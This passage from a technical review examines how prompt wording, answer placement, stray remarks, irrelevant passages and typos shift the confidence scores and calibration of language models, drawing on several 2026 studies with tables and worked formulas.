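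### The part of the prompt that matters

To find out which words were responsible, Kim and Kang built up the original prompt piece by piece and rescored the same answers each time. Each table cell gives two values, first for replies starting with "Answer:" and then for replies starting with "Guess:".

| User's message | Mean token confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.185 / 0.229 | 0.549 / 0.611 |
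| Plus an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 / 0.582 | 0.722 / 0.719 |
| Original prompt without the probability request | 0.608 / 0.663 | 0.742 / 0.759 |
| Full original prompt | 0.612 / 0.732 | 0.709 / 0.757 |

Most of the rise comes from the instruction to give only a short guess. A bare question probably leaves a chat model free to reply in a full sentence, so a one-word answer is an unlikely opening even when the model can answer correctly. Adding the probability request to a prompt with "Guess:" raises mean confidence from 0.663 to 0.732 but leaves AUROC almost unchanged, so the higher confidence doesn't improve the ranking. With "Answer:" instead, the request hardly changes confidence and slightly worsens the ranking. The effect of each phrase depends on the others, so one can't assign it a fixed share of the total.

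Results on multiple-choice questions support this explanation. When both prompts asked for a letter only, ECE changed by at most 0.057 in four of the five models. In the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, it changed by 0.343 on science questions and 0.148 on MMLU, so asking for a letter doesn't guarantee a stable ECE.

Even for a single letter, token confidence is commonly computed as either the raw probability of the chosen letter or that probability divided by the total probability of all the valid letters. Suppose "B" has a probability of 0.3, the other valid letters share 0.1, and the remaining 0.6 goes to words such as "The" that would open a longer reply. The raw score is 0.3 and the normalized score is 0.75. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the two scores on five small open models, five datasets and five prompt variants. The choice of score changed ECE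 by 0.149 on average, and in the most extreme case ECE was 0.891 with raw scores and 0.066 with normalized ones. The differences were largest for prompts that contained worked examples or asked for reasoning, where more of the probability can go to tokens other than the answer.

Fitting a correction in one prompt and using it in another can do more harm than no correction. Kim and Kang used isotonic regression, which adjusts the level of the scores without reversing their order. When they fitted and tested it in the same prompt, the Brier score was 0.170 for the original prompt and 0.196 for the bare question. When they fitted it in one prompt and applied it in the other, the Brier score rose to about 0.32 in both directions, worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would give. They therefore recommend reading token confidence in the prompt that produced the answer, if the model is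 scoring its own answers, and setting any threshold in that same prompt.

### Who appears to have given the answer

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whose answer it appears to be. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed every option of each MMLU question in the user's turn and in the assistant's turn. Averaged over six open models, confidence was higher in the assistant's turn by 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for a stated percentage and 26.8 for a phrase such as "somewhat high". The difference varied widely between models; for stated percentages, it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 in Qwen3 30B. In GPT-5.2, the one commercial model in the study, the differences for the three methods were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points, respectively.

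This result is the opposite of what one might expect from sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the position of an answer acts as evidence, because a model would not have given the answer unless it had been fairly confident. But part of the difference may come from the wording. One prompt said "your answer" and the other "the answer", and they introduced the question differently. Kim and Kang's results show that such wording can matter.

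Whether the model actually wrote the answer seems to have a smaller effect. Kim and Kang placed different answers after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability, without telling it where the answer came from. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer. The two studies used different models and questions, so their results aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that placing an answer in the assistant's turn raises the model's confidence in it, even if the model would not have chosen it.

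Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose copying the model's answer into a new user message and asking there how likely it is to be correct. This takes one extra call and no retraining. ECE was lower with the answer in the user's turn, by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases. The scores were still too high, since the totals for the four options of a question averaged between 135% and 243%.

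The test favours the remedy, because three of the four options are always wrong. Among answers right only 25% of the time, almost anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration. A deployed model, by contrast, gives its top-ranked option, which was right 58% to 83% of the time for the chat models in this study. Results on tasks without listed options are more reassuring. ECE was 0.08 to 0.14 lower in the user's turn on grade-school mathematics, and 0.06 to 0.08 lower on questions about common misconceptions.

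The remedy may not help anyone rank answers, because the evidence for it consists of ECE, Brier scores and average confidence. It could also worsen confidence scores that are already too low, as DeepSeek Flash's P(True) was in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues. Anyone considering the remedy should first try it on marked answers from their own system.

### Praise, criticism and stray remarks

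Remarks unrelated to the question can also raise stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of putting short remarks before the task. Some praised the model ("Your last answer was perfect"), some told it that its earlier responses were totally wrong, and some were nonsense, such as a sentence about discussing philosophy with a toaster. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then answered questions from eight classification tasks and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers correlated these ratings with token confidence, the probability of the chosen option.

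| Added text | Mean stated confidence | Correlation with token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Instruction to match the model's probabilities | 8.40 | 0.223 |

Approval, irrelevant remarks and even criticism all raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token confidence. Asking the models to report their internal probabilities did not strengthen the correlation. The increases in confidence are small, at most 0.38 points on the ten-point scale, and the evidence for some of them is weak. Three of the eight comparisons remain significant after Holm's correction: higher confidence after approval, and weaker correlations after criticism and after irrelevant remarks. The models also answered again each time, so some of the change may come from different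 answers.

A weaker correlation doesn't prove that calibration got worse, because token confidence can be wrong too. The correlation was also low to begin with, averaging only 0.135 across the 30 models in the main part of the study. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to stated confidence ratings bunching together, which hides differences between questions. The examples in a prompt can also cause bunching. Two examples with identical confidence ratings narrowed the range of the model's own ratings, and an example with a very high rating pushed most of them up to between 8 and 10.

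Asking a model for a rating can itself lower its token confidence. In raw models, average token confidence fell from 0.617 without the request to 0.569 or 0.596 with it, depending on the template, while accuracy barely changed. Chat models showed no significant difference.

### Why another study found stable scores

Xia and colleagues reached a more comforting conclusion. They tested ten scoring methods on 11 models and four question-answering datasets, with ten wordings of the instruction. Let $c_{im}$ be the confidence score for question $i$ after wording $m$, and let $I_i$ be the set of wordings whose answers mean the same as the answer to the default wording. Then

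$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{SD}\bigl(\{c_{im} : m \in I_i\}\bigr)$$

where SD is the standard deviation. The table gives the range over the four datasets for six of the ten methods; the last two columns belong to two further measures.

| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.94–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.16–0.20 |
| Token confidence after Platt scaling | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.03–0.05 |
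| P(True) | 0.93–0.95 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Stated confidence | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.03–0.08 |
| Probe at the last token of the answer | 0.86–0.92 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.10–0.23 |
| Probe at the last token of the question | 0.96–0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

These robustness figures look better than they are. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the lowest possible robustness is 0.5 rather than 0. Robustness would fall that low only if the score jumped between 0 and 1 on every question. If the score did this on one question in ten and stayed constant on the rest, robustness would be 0.95. With one question in fifty, it would be 0.99.

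A model's confidence can jump between extremes when a question is reworded, even if its answer stays the same. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers to ten wordings of a question about the element with the symbol Ti, but stated a confidence of 1.00 for five of them and 0.00 for the other five. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters correctly named the anode as the electrode where oxidation occurs, and its P(True) split in the same way. These two examples don't show how common the problem is.

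Averaging can't explain the whole conflict with Kim and Kang. With only two prompts, the standard deviation is half the difference between the scores, so Kim and Kang's average shift of 0.583 corresponds to a robustness of at most 0.71, whereas token confidence scored 0.94 to 0.95 in the test by Xia and colleagues. The main reason is probably that all ten wordings in that test demanded a concise reply, with phrases such as "give ONLY the answer". Xia and colleagues varied the rest of the instruction but not this demand, which had the largest effect in Kim and Kang's study. Across the six combinations in Kim and Kang's table that ask for a short guess, mean confidence ranges from 0.562 to 0.732, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. That corresponds to a robustness of at most 0.94, so the two studies nearly agree about mild changes.

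The formula also leaves out wordings that changed the answer, which were 12% of the total on one dataset and 36% on another. This is right for a measure of fixed answers, but a user of the system would also see the answers change.

The main test was especially mild for stated confidence because the researchers reworded only the request for an answer and kept the later question about confidence the same. When they reworded the confidence question instead, using different scales, synonyms and verbal phrases, average robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913.

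Meyer and colleagues did something similar with P(True) on 99 fixed trivia answers from each of two models. One new prompt paraphrased the question of whether the answer was correct, and the other asked for the probability that it was wrong, which the researchers subtracted from one.

| Model | New prompt | Mean absolute change | Answers crossing 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9.1% |
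| DeepSeek Flash | Reversed question | 0.043 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reversed question | 0.066 | 6.1% |

These changes amount to a robustness of 0.96 to 0.98 on Xia and colleagues' measure. A score can look very robust on that measure even when the changes move 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold.

Each percentage represents only four to nine answers, and the 95% intervals together span about 2% to 16%. The effect on ranking is also uncertain because the test contained so few errors. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, but both new prompts lowered Sonnet's. The unchanged prompt was also not run a second time for comparison. Sonnet ran at its provider's default setting, which may include randomness, so some of its answers might have crossed the threshold even if the prompt had stayed the same.

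High robustness also doesn't show that a score is good. Platt scaling passes each raw score through a fitted S-shaped curve, which preserves the order of the answers. It raised the robustness of token confidence to 0.99 while AUROC stayed the same on all four datasets. Scaling moved the scores closer together, which shrank both the shifts caused by prompt changes and the differences between answers. With a threshold adjusted to match, the system would withhold the same answers as before.

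A score can also be consistently wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard ten-option questions, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that the stated confidence of five small models was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. The models remained overconfident when the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

### Scores that barely depend on the answer

A useful score should stay the same when only the prompt's wording changes, but it should change when the answer does. To test this, Xia and colleagues kept the prompt fixed, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Stability is one minus the average standard deviation of the scores within the largest group. For sensitivity, let $A_i$ be the largest group for question $i$, let $B_i$ be the smallest, and let $\Delta(A, B)$ be the average absolute difference between the score of an answer in $A$ and that of an answer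 in $B$:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\Delta(A_i, B_i) - \Delta(A_i, A_i)\bigr|$$

Subtracting $\Delta(A_i, A_i)$ removes the variation among answers that mean the same thing. A probe on the question alone has a sensitivity of exactly zero, since it gives every answer the same score. Stated confidence is only slightly more sensitive, at 0.03 to 0.08, even though the model has the answer in its context. P(True), raw token confidence and the probe on the answer are more sensitive.

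The measure is easy to compute because it needs no answer key, but for the same reason it does not show whether confidence changed in the right direction. When asked which lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters stated a confidence of 1.00 for the wrong answer, "Convex", and 0.00 for the right answer, "Concave". Its sensitivity on that question was still 1.00, the best possible value.

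In a further check that used correctness, Xia and colleagues separated pairs of groups that were both right or both wrong from pairs in which only one was right. The sensitivity of P(True) was 0.231 for the former and 0.347 for the latter, so P(True) changed more when only one group was right. The sensitivity of stated confidence was almost the same for both, at 0.084 and 0.089.

Kim and Kang found a similar pattern when they supplied the answers. On average, models were only 5.6 points more confident in the correct answer than in another model's wrong answer to the same question. They gave the correct answer lower confidence in 22% of pairs and equal confidence in 46%. The form of a correct answer could affect confidence more than its correctness did. On trivia questions, models were 11.4 points more confident in the dataset's main form of the answer than in the first alternative it listed,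 although both were correct. When Kim and Kang used the alternative form, models were slightly more confident in the wrong answers than in the correct ones. Models did give absurd answers low confidence, averaging only 18% when the supplied answer was the correct answer to a different question.

Stated confidence may therefore reflect the question more than the answer. It can still help identify questions a model is likely to get wrong, but it is a poor way to choose between two plausible answers or to check an answer from another system.

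### What to record with a confidence score

Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for studies that compare stated and token confidence. Most of it is equally useful for reproducing a score or transferring it to another system.

| Choice | What to record |
|---|---|
| Generating prompt | The prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer |
| Scored answer | Confirmation that the score and the grade refer to the model's own answer |
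| Scoring context | The full prompt, the chat template and the place where the answer starts |
| Token aggregation | How the token probabilities become one number |
| Correctness rule | The marking rule and the answer format |
| Metrics | A ranking measure such as AUROC next to ECE |
| ECE estimator | The method and the number of bins |
| Uncertainty | Paired intervals for any difference between two scores |
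| Supplied answer | Its source and exact wording, if the model rates a given answer |

Of these choices, the scoring context had the largest effect, changing the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence by 0.287 on average. When token confidence was read after the bare question, a stricter marking rule changed that difference by 0.181, another way of combining token probabilities by 0.054, and another ECE estimator by at most 0.027. Saving the exact prompt is therefore a higher priority than choosing the number of bins.

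Karmakar and Chatterjee would also report whether the token probabilities are normalized and how often the software extracted a stated confidence. With one paraphrase of the task, the software found a number in only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies about the sentiment of film reviews, so an average confidence would describe almost none of the model's answers.

They also recommend recording how the software finds the answer in a reply, because a new prompt can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. When they asked for reasoning before the answer but still marked the first character of the reply, accuracy on a science test appeared to fall by 72% to 88%. Most of the answers were correct, and better extraction from the same replies recovered nearly all of the loss. Without that check, the result would have looked like a large drop in accuracy that the confidence score had failed to detect.

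## What typos, lost formatting and irrelevant text do to confidence

Typos tend to lower a model's accuracy, and well-calibrated confidence would fall by the same amount. In the French test by Yu and colleagues, confidence did fall, but often by less than accuracy did. In other tests, confidence either rose or hardly changed while accuracy dropped. Monitoring average confidence reveals the problem only if confidence falls.

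### Irrelevant passages can raise confidence

Retrieval-augmented generation systems search a collection of documents and put the passages they find in the prompt. Some of these passages are usually useless. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how such passages affect stated confidence in *NOVA*. Their baseline prompt contained a question and one passage that supported the right answer. They then added two passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were either irrelevant, related to the topic but insufficient to answer the question, or in favour of a wrong answer. The models reasoned in writing before giving an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%.

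The main comparison used Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek trained to reason. Average confidence rose when irrelevant or related passages accompanied the supporting one, but the ranking of answers by confidence got worse. Irrelevant passages lowered AUROC by 8.6% in Llama and 15.7% in the DeepSeek model, and related passages lowered it by 4.6% and 10.7%, respectively. These figures appear to be percentage points, as elsewhere in the study, so 8.6% means a fall of 0.086.

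A second test covered four datasets and put the supporting passage first, second or third. The table gives the range over the three positions.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama: ECE | Llama: AUROC | DeepSeek model: ECE | DeepSeek model: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting passage only | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| Plus two irrelevant ones | 0.162–0.164 | 0.533–0.564 | 0.116–0.124 | 0.595–0.618 |
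| Plus two related ones | 0.139–0.145 | 0.574–0.590 | 0.127–0.137 | 0.585–0.607 |
| Plus two that support a wrong answer | 0.445–0.525 | 0.431–0.599 | 0.462–0.509 | 0.479–0.505 |

Adding irrelevant passages lowered AUROC wherever the supporting passage was placed, but the size of the drop is uncertain. Llama lost 12 to 15 points in this test and the DeepSeek model lost 4 to 6, whereas the DeepSeek model lost more in the main comparison. Confidence probably rose only modestly. Llama's ECE grew by about 0.07. If Llama was overconfident in every bin both with and without the irrelevant passages, the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew by the same amount, so its confidence could have risen by more than that only if its accuracy rose too. By the same reasoning, the limit on the rise for the DeepSeek model is below 0.02.

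Added passages may not count as a trivial change, although irrelevant ones do meet the definition of a surface change. When a prompt presents passages as search results, irrelevant ones are also evidence that the search was less reliable. That could justify slightly lower confidence, but there is no comparable reason for higher confidence.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a prompt's length itself makes models more confident. We can't tell from their comparison whether this is true, because they changed both the length of the prompt and its content. Repeating the supporting passage three times would be one way to separate the two.

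Passages that support a wrong answer change the evidence, not just the surface of the prompt. Confidence ought to fall when the sources disagree, yet it stayed about the same in both models while ECE rose by more than 30 points. One question was about the home planet of Maggie's father in *The Simpsons*, and the three passages named three different planets. Llama's reasoning mentioned the conflict, but its answer was a wrong planet, with a stated confidence of 80%.

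Searching still improved calibration overall. Llama's average ECE was 0.455 with ordinary search results in the prompt and 0.538 without them. Both figures are poor, and the models are small and no longer recent.

### Swapped letters can lower accuracy and leave confidence alone

Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of hidden positions and fills them in over several steps, beginning with those it is most certain about. Seeing the whole row at once might help it cope with damaged text. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) tested this in *Unsure but Certain* by giving LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, 400 grade-school mathematics problems, each in its original form and with swapped characters. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, each recorded at the step when the model filled in that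 token.

| Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.560 | 0.988 | 0.428 | 0.666 |
| Swapped characters | 0.373 | 0.982 | 0.610 | 0.575 |

ECE matches the overconfidence gap in both rows, so its rise of 0.18 comes almost entirely from the loss of accuracy. Confidence fell by 0.006, but it would have had to fall by 0.187 to keep the gap from growing. On the altered questions, mean confidence was only 0.0022 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The error rate rose from 44% to 63%, while a dashboard showing mean confidence to two decimal places would have dropped only from 0.99 to 0.98.

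Yadav and colleagues ran the same test on a second diffusion model, DREAM, and on two standard models. The table gives values for the original questions first, then the altered ones. The last column uses a separate threshold for each model, set for 80% coverage.

| Model | AUROC | Errors with confidence above 0.95 | Errors that clear the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 0.666 / 0.575 | 100% / 99.2% | 73.9% / 77.7% |
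| DREAM 7B (diffusion) | 0.565 / 0.540 | 77.8% / 18.0% | 72.2% / 77.5% |
| Llama 3 8B (standard) | 0.741 / 0.628 | 2.4% / 2.2% | 54.9% / 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (standard) | 0.624 / 0.612 | 8.4% / 8.9% | 72.3% / 75.6% |

Not all diffusion models keep their confidence constant. DREAM's scores dropped sharply, with far fewer of its errors remaining above 0.95, but its ranking of answers was close to guessing both before and after. A drop in confidence therefore does not guarantee that the score has become more useful.

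The column for errors above 0.95 makes the standard models look much safer than they were. Llama 3's confidence on the altered questions averaged about 0.89, just below that cutoff, while only 31.5% of its answers were right. Its ECE was 0.576, nearly as bad as LLaDA's. The 80% threshold gives a fairer comparison. With a score that ranked answers at random, it would let through 80% of the errors, and on the altered questions it let through between 75% and 78% for all four models. Llama 3 had the largest increase because it had let through the fewest errors on the original questions.

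In tests by Yadav and colleagues, the two standard models ranked answers better than the diffusion models on questions with swapped characters. The average difference in AUROC was 0.063 on those questions and 0.068 on the originals, so the swaps didn't widen it. Of the pairwise differences on the altered questions, only the one between Llama 3 and DREAM was statistically significant. Yadav and colleagues conclude that noise leaves standard models with a more useful score than diffusion models, which is a stronger claim than these data support.

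### Whether the model repairs the question first

Yadav and colleagues propose that a model can be sure of its answer to a garbled question because it, without saying so, turns the damaged text into a sensible problem and solves that instead. Its confidence would then refer to the repaired version. If the repair is wrong, high confidence in the arithmetic can be justified even though the user gets a wrong answer.

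To test this, they took the damaged problems that the model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 0.9. They asked the model to rewrite each one as a clean problem, then had it solve the rewrite.

| Result | LLaDA | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from the original problem that the rewrite contained | 73.8% | 68.7% |
| Rewrites that led to the right answer | 23.3% | 22.6% |
| Rewrites that led to the same wrong answer as before | 27.2% | 26.9% |

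Both models could restore much of the text, and in nearly a quarter of cases this was enough to correct the answer. This fits the idea of a silent repair, since the text often still held the information needed to read the question. But if the model had made the same repair both times, the same wrong answer should have come back in most cases, and it came back in only about a quarter. About half of the rewrites led to a different wrong answer. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up over the two steps, which is possible but leaves the silent repair explanation unconfirmed. The test also shows what a model can do on request, which may differ from what it does when it answers directly.

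Repair can't by itself explain LLaDA's higher scores, because Llama 3 did equally well on the rewriting task. Some answers may also have been marked wrong only because a swap changed the problem. If 15 became 51, a model that correctly solved the altered problem got no credit. Anyone who repeats the test on mathematics should leave the digits unchanged, as Yu and colleagues did.

A probe on LLaDA's hidden states could tell altered questions from original ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. But when Yadav and colleagues used the probe's output to rank answers, the AUROC was only 0.533. When every question contains typos, detecting them does little to show which answers are wrong.

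### Typos, stray sentences and missing punctuation in decision models

A decision model takes a text and a list of allowed answers and returns a probability for each answer, without generating text. Developers use these models to route requests, moderate content or decide which cases need a person, so the scores are often compared directly with a threshold. Delaunay (2026) audited seven open decision models in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* and ran six of them on altered inputs. The 450 inputs came from two sets of sentence pairs, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, and from a set of artificial emergency-room notes.

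Delaunay's typos affected only content words of at least three letters and left negations such as "not" and "never" unchanged. The irrelevant sentence was neutral and, for the sentence pairs, shared no content word with the statement to be judged. A third edit put everything in lower case and removed the punctuation, as in a raw transcript. The table gives the range over the six models.

| Edit | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers that changed |
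|---|---|---|
| Typos in 20% of content words | −11.3 to −3.3 | 6.0% to 16.0% |
| One irrelevant sentence | −3.3 to +1.3 | 2.0% to 6.9% |
| Lower case, no punctuation | −4.0 to +0.4 | 0.9% to 5.6% |

Lost formatting and an irrelevant sentence did little damage on average, although they changed up to one answer in fifteen. The emergency notes were affected least. With typos in 20% of the words, the smallest Qwen-based model, Tev1-0.8B, lost 1.3 points of accuracy on these notes, compared with 12 and 16 points on the two sets of sentence pairs. A note usually mentions several symptoms, so one misspelled word rarely hides the emergency.

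The audit reports changes in ECE instead of mean confidence, but for one set of sentence pairs the direction can be worked out. Tev1-0.8B was badly overconfident on it to begin with. Suppose that it was overconfident in every bin, so that ECE equalled the gap. With the typos ECE rose by 0.059, and since ECE is never smaller than the gap, the gap can have grown by at most that much:

$$\Delta\text{mean confidence} = \Delta\text{gap} + \Delta\text{accuracy} \le 0.059 - 0.160 = -0.101$$

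Mean confidence must then have fallen by at least 10 points. Confidence should fall when a question gets harder, though this drop may have been too small. The estimate is rough because the set has only 150 pairs and the 95% interval for the change in ECE runs from about 0 to 0.14. At the upper end, confidence could have fallen by as little as 2 points.

When Delaunay added a second question to the request, an irrelevant question affected the answers less than a related one. "Is the text written in English?" changed at most 0.7% of the answers to multiple-choice questions and 1.8% of the answers to yes-or-no questions. A second question about the content changed 11.1% of the multiple-choice answers of Nimble-9B, one of the larger models, and on average moved 0.221 of the probability from some options to others, compared with 0.028 for the irrelevant question. A developer who bundles related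 questions to save time can therefore shift the scores more than a user's typos would.

The score can also change when the input doesn't. Ollama, the software that ran these models, returns a field named "confidence" that it computes from the option probabilities. For $K$ options with probabilities $p_k$, one version used the first formula below and a later version the second:

$$c_{\text{old}} = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_k p_k \ln p_k, \qquad c_{\text{new}} = \frac{\max_k p_k - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

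Option probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043 give 0.632 with the old formula and 0.844 with the new one. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would have released an answer after the software update that it used to withhold. Neither number is meant to estimate the chance that the answer is right, so the largest option probability is a better starting point for a calibrated score.

### One extra word

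Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added one word to the end of each question. The word was polite ("kindly"), random ("banana") or insulting, with the insults graded by a toxicity score from 0 to 1. They used 900 questions on science, arithmetic and general knowledge, and limited each answer to one token. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the seven models.

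| Model | No extra word | Polite | Random | Strong insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 59.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.9 | 32.3 | 30.4 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.4 | 19.9 | 15.7 | 15.6 |

Random words did about as much harm as strong insults, so tone is not the main problem. Limiting answers to one token probably makes the models more fragile than they are in normal use, because they can't work through the arithmetic questions. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant.

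For the open models, Shimgekar and colleagues also measured entropy and perplexity. Entropy describes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Perplexity, for a one-token answer, is one divided by the probability of that token, so a lower value means higher token confidence. Entropy rose with the toxicity of the added word on all three sets of questions, which suggests more uncertainty, but perplexity fell slightly, which suggests less.

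These results can both be true. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.60 and a single alternative 0.40, so entropy is 0.67 and perplexity is 1.67. Adding an insult to the prompt then raises the answer's probability to 0.62 and splits the remaining 0.38 equally among ten alternatives. Entropy rises to 1.54, but perplexity falls to 1.61 because the chosen answer is slightly more probable. A system that uses token confidence would register a small rise in confidence, while one that uses entropy would register a warning.

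Going from no toxicity to the maximum raised entropy by only 0.01 to 0.07, while differences between models were often more than ten times as large. Random words caused much of the accuracy loss but have low toxicity scores, so the analysis can't show whether uncertainty rose where accuracy fell most.

### More damage does not always mean less confidence

Evidence from running text is more indirect. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied random edits to 300 Wikipedia passages, gave them to small GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, and measured the negative log-likelihood, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. This is not a confidence score in the usual sense, because the models were not answering questions. The table gives the averages for the smallest GPT-2 model.

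| Share edited | Random characters | Keyboard typos | Random tokens | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| 5% | 6.10 | 5.91 | 4.81 | 4.21 |
| 30% | 7.21 | 7.19 | 8.57 | 5.43 |
| 50% | 6.73 | 6.96 | 10.24 | 6.07 |

A value of 3.92 corresponds to a typical token probability of 2.0%, and 6.10 to 0.2%. Changing one character in twenty cut the typical probability by a factor of about nine, far more than replacing one word in twenty with a synonym did. Character changes have a larger effect partly because a single wrong letter can break a familiar word into several rare tokens.

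The model assigned a higher probability to text with half of its characters replaced than to text with 30% replaced. It probably adapts to garbled text once there is enough of it, and predicts more of the same. A score may therefore not keep falling as the input gets worse, and testing only one level of corruption could miss the point where the trend reverses. Chan and colleagues also measured entropy, but their measure describes how widely parts of the network spread their attention over the input, not how sure the model is of its output.

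### When the nouns are gone

Some edits remove information that a reader needs to answer the question. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from pairs of sentences and asked language models whether the second sentence followed from the first. "A man is playing a guitar" becomes "A is playing a". Earlier experiments had found that people often can't label such pairs. Deleting the nouns is more than a surface change, because the original answer key is for a question the model never saw. A good score should fall towards 33%, the accuracy of guessing among three possible answers.

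Many of the models settled on one answer instead. With the nouns removed, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to between 96% and 99% of the pairs on three test sets. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one answer to 87% of the pairs in MNLI, the best-known of these sets, up from 52% when the sentences were intact. GPT-4o's share rose from 38% to 65%.

These shares describe the model's answers, not its confidence. A model that always chooses "neutral" might assign it a probability of 0.4, which would be a sensible response to a text with parts missing, or 0.95, which would be severe overconfidence. The same answer to every question in a balanced three-way test is right a third of the time, so at 0.95 the gap between confidence and accuracy would be 0.62. A test of this kind should therefore record the probabilities as well.

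A fixed preference for one answer can also hide information that the model still has. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis computed each answer's average score over all pairs and subtracted it before choosing the highest. Suppose the scores for one pair are 0.35 for "follows", 0.60 for "neutral" and 0.05 for "contradicts", and the averages are 0.20, 0.65 and 0.15. The model's original choice is "neutral", but subtracting the averages gives 0.15, −0.05 and −0.10, so the choice becomes "follows". For GPT-4o, this correction reduced the loss of accuracy on MNLI from 28.2 to 20.9 points. Part of the loss therefore came from a shift in the overall level of the scores, which still differed from pair to pair in a useful way.

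GPT-4o still got about 61% of the MNLI pairs right with all the nouns removed. Models can do this because the people who wrote the pairs left cues in them, such as using "not" and "never" more often in contradictions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked this with new pairs that no model could have seen in training. All eight language models kept more of their above-chance accuracy on pairs in MNLI's style (50% to 75%) than on pairs without the usual cues (37% to 57%).

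If confidence and accuracy both stay high after an edit, the score looks well calibrated, but the model may be relying on cues that a real user's question won't contain. The test is therefore worth repeating on questions from the system's own users. The share of the most common answer is also a useful warning sign on those questions, because measuring it requires no answer key and it can jump even when mean confidence doesn't change.

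## How to find out why confidence rose

The cause of a rise in confidence determines how useful the score still is. A new threshold is enough if the scores have shifted but kept the same ranking, but no threshold can correct a changed ranking. The table lists the main possible causes, several of which can act at once, with a check for each. Most of the checks keep the answer fixed.

| Cause | Check | Effect on the scores |
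|---|---|---|
| Sharper logits | Compare the log-odds between options before and after the edit | Mostly their level |
| A label that the prompt favours | Replace the question with a blank | Level within each label, order between labels |
| Chat template | Sample answers with and without it | Unknown |
| An answer already in the context | Mask it and score the answer again | Level and order |
| Commitment to the model's own answer | Swap in other answers and ask for stated confidence | Mostly level, if the model rates only its own answers |
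| Phrases in the reasoning | Edit the phrases and score the same answer again | Unclear |

These checks don't cover the silent repair of garbled questions that Yadav and colleagues proposed.

### Sharper logits

Logits are the numbers $z_i$ that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Multiplying them all by the same factor makes the distribution sharper or flatter. The table shows three options before and after their logits double, with entropy in nats (calculated using natural logarithms).

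| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |

The top probability rises by 20 points, although the options stay in the same order and the model has no new information about the question.

Sharpening has less effect on how different questions rank by confidence, but it can change the ranking. With two options, the top probability depends only on the gap between the logits, so doubling every gap leaves the questions in the same order. With more options, the order can change. For example, if one question has logits of 1, 0, −10 and −10, only two options have a significant probability. If another has logits of 1.8, 0, 0 and 0, one option leads three equal ones. Their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.67. Doubling the logits raises these to 0.88 and 0.92, so the second question now ranks higher. If an edit sharpens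 some questions more than others, the order can change even with two options.

Log-odds provide a simple check, because the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the gap between their logits:

$$\ell = \ln\frac{p_A}{p_B} = z_A - z_B$$

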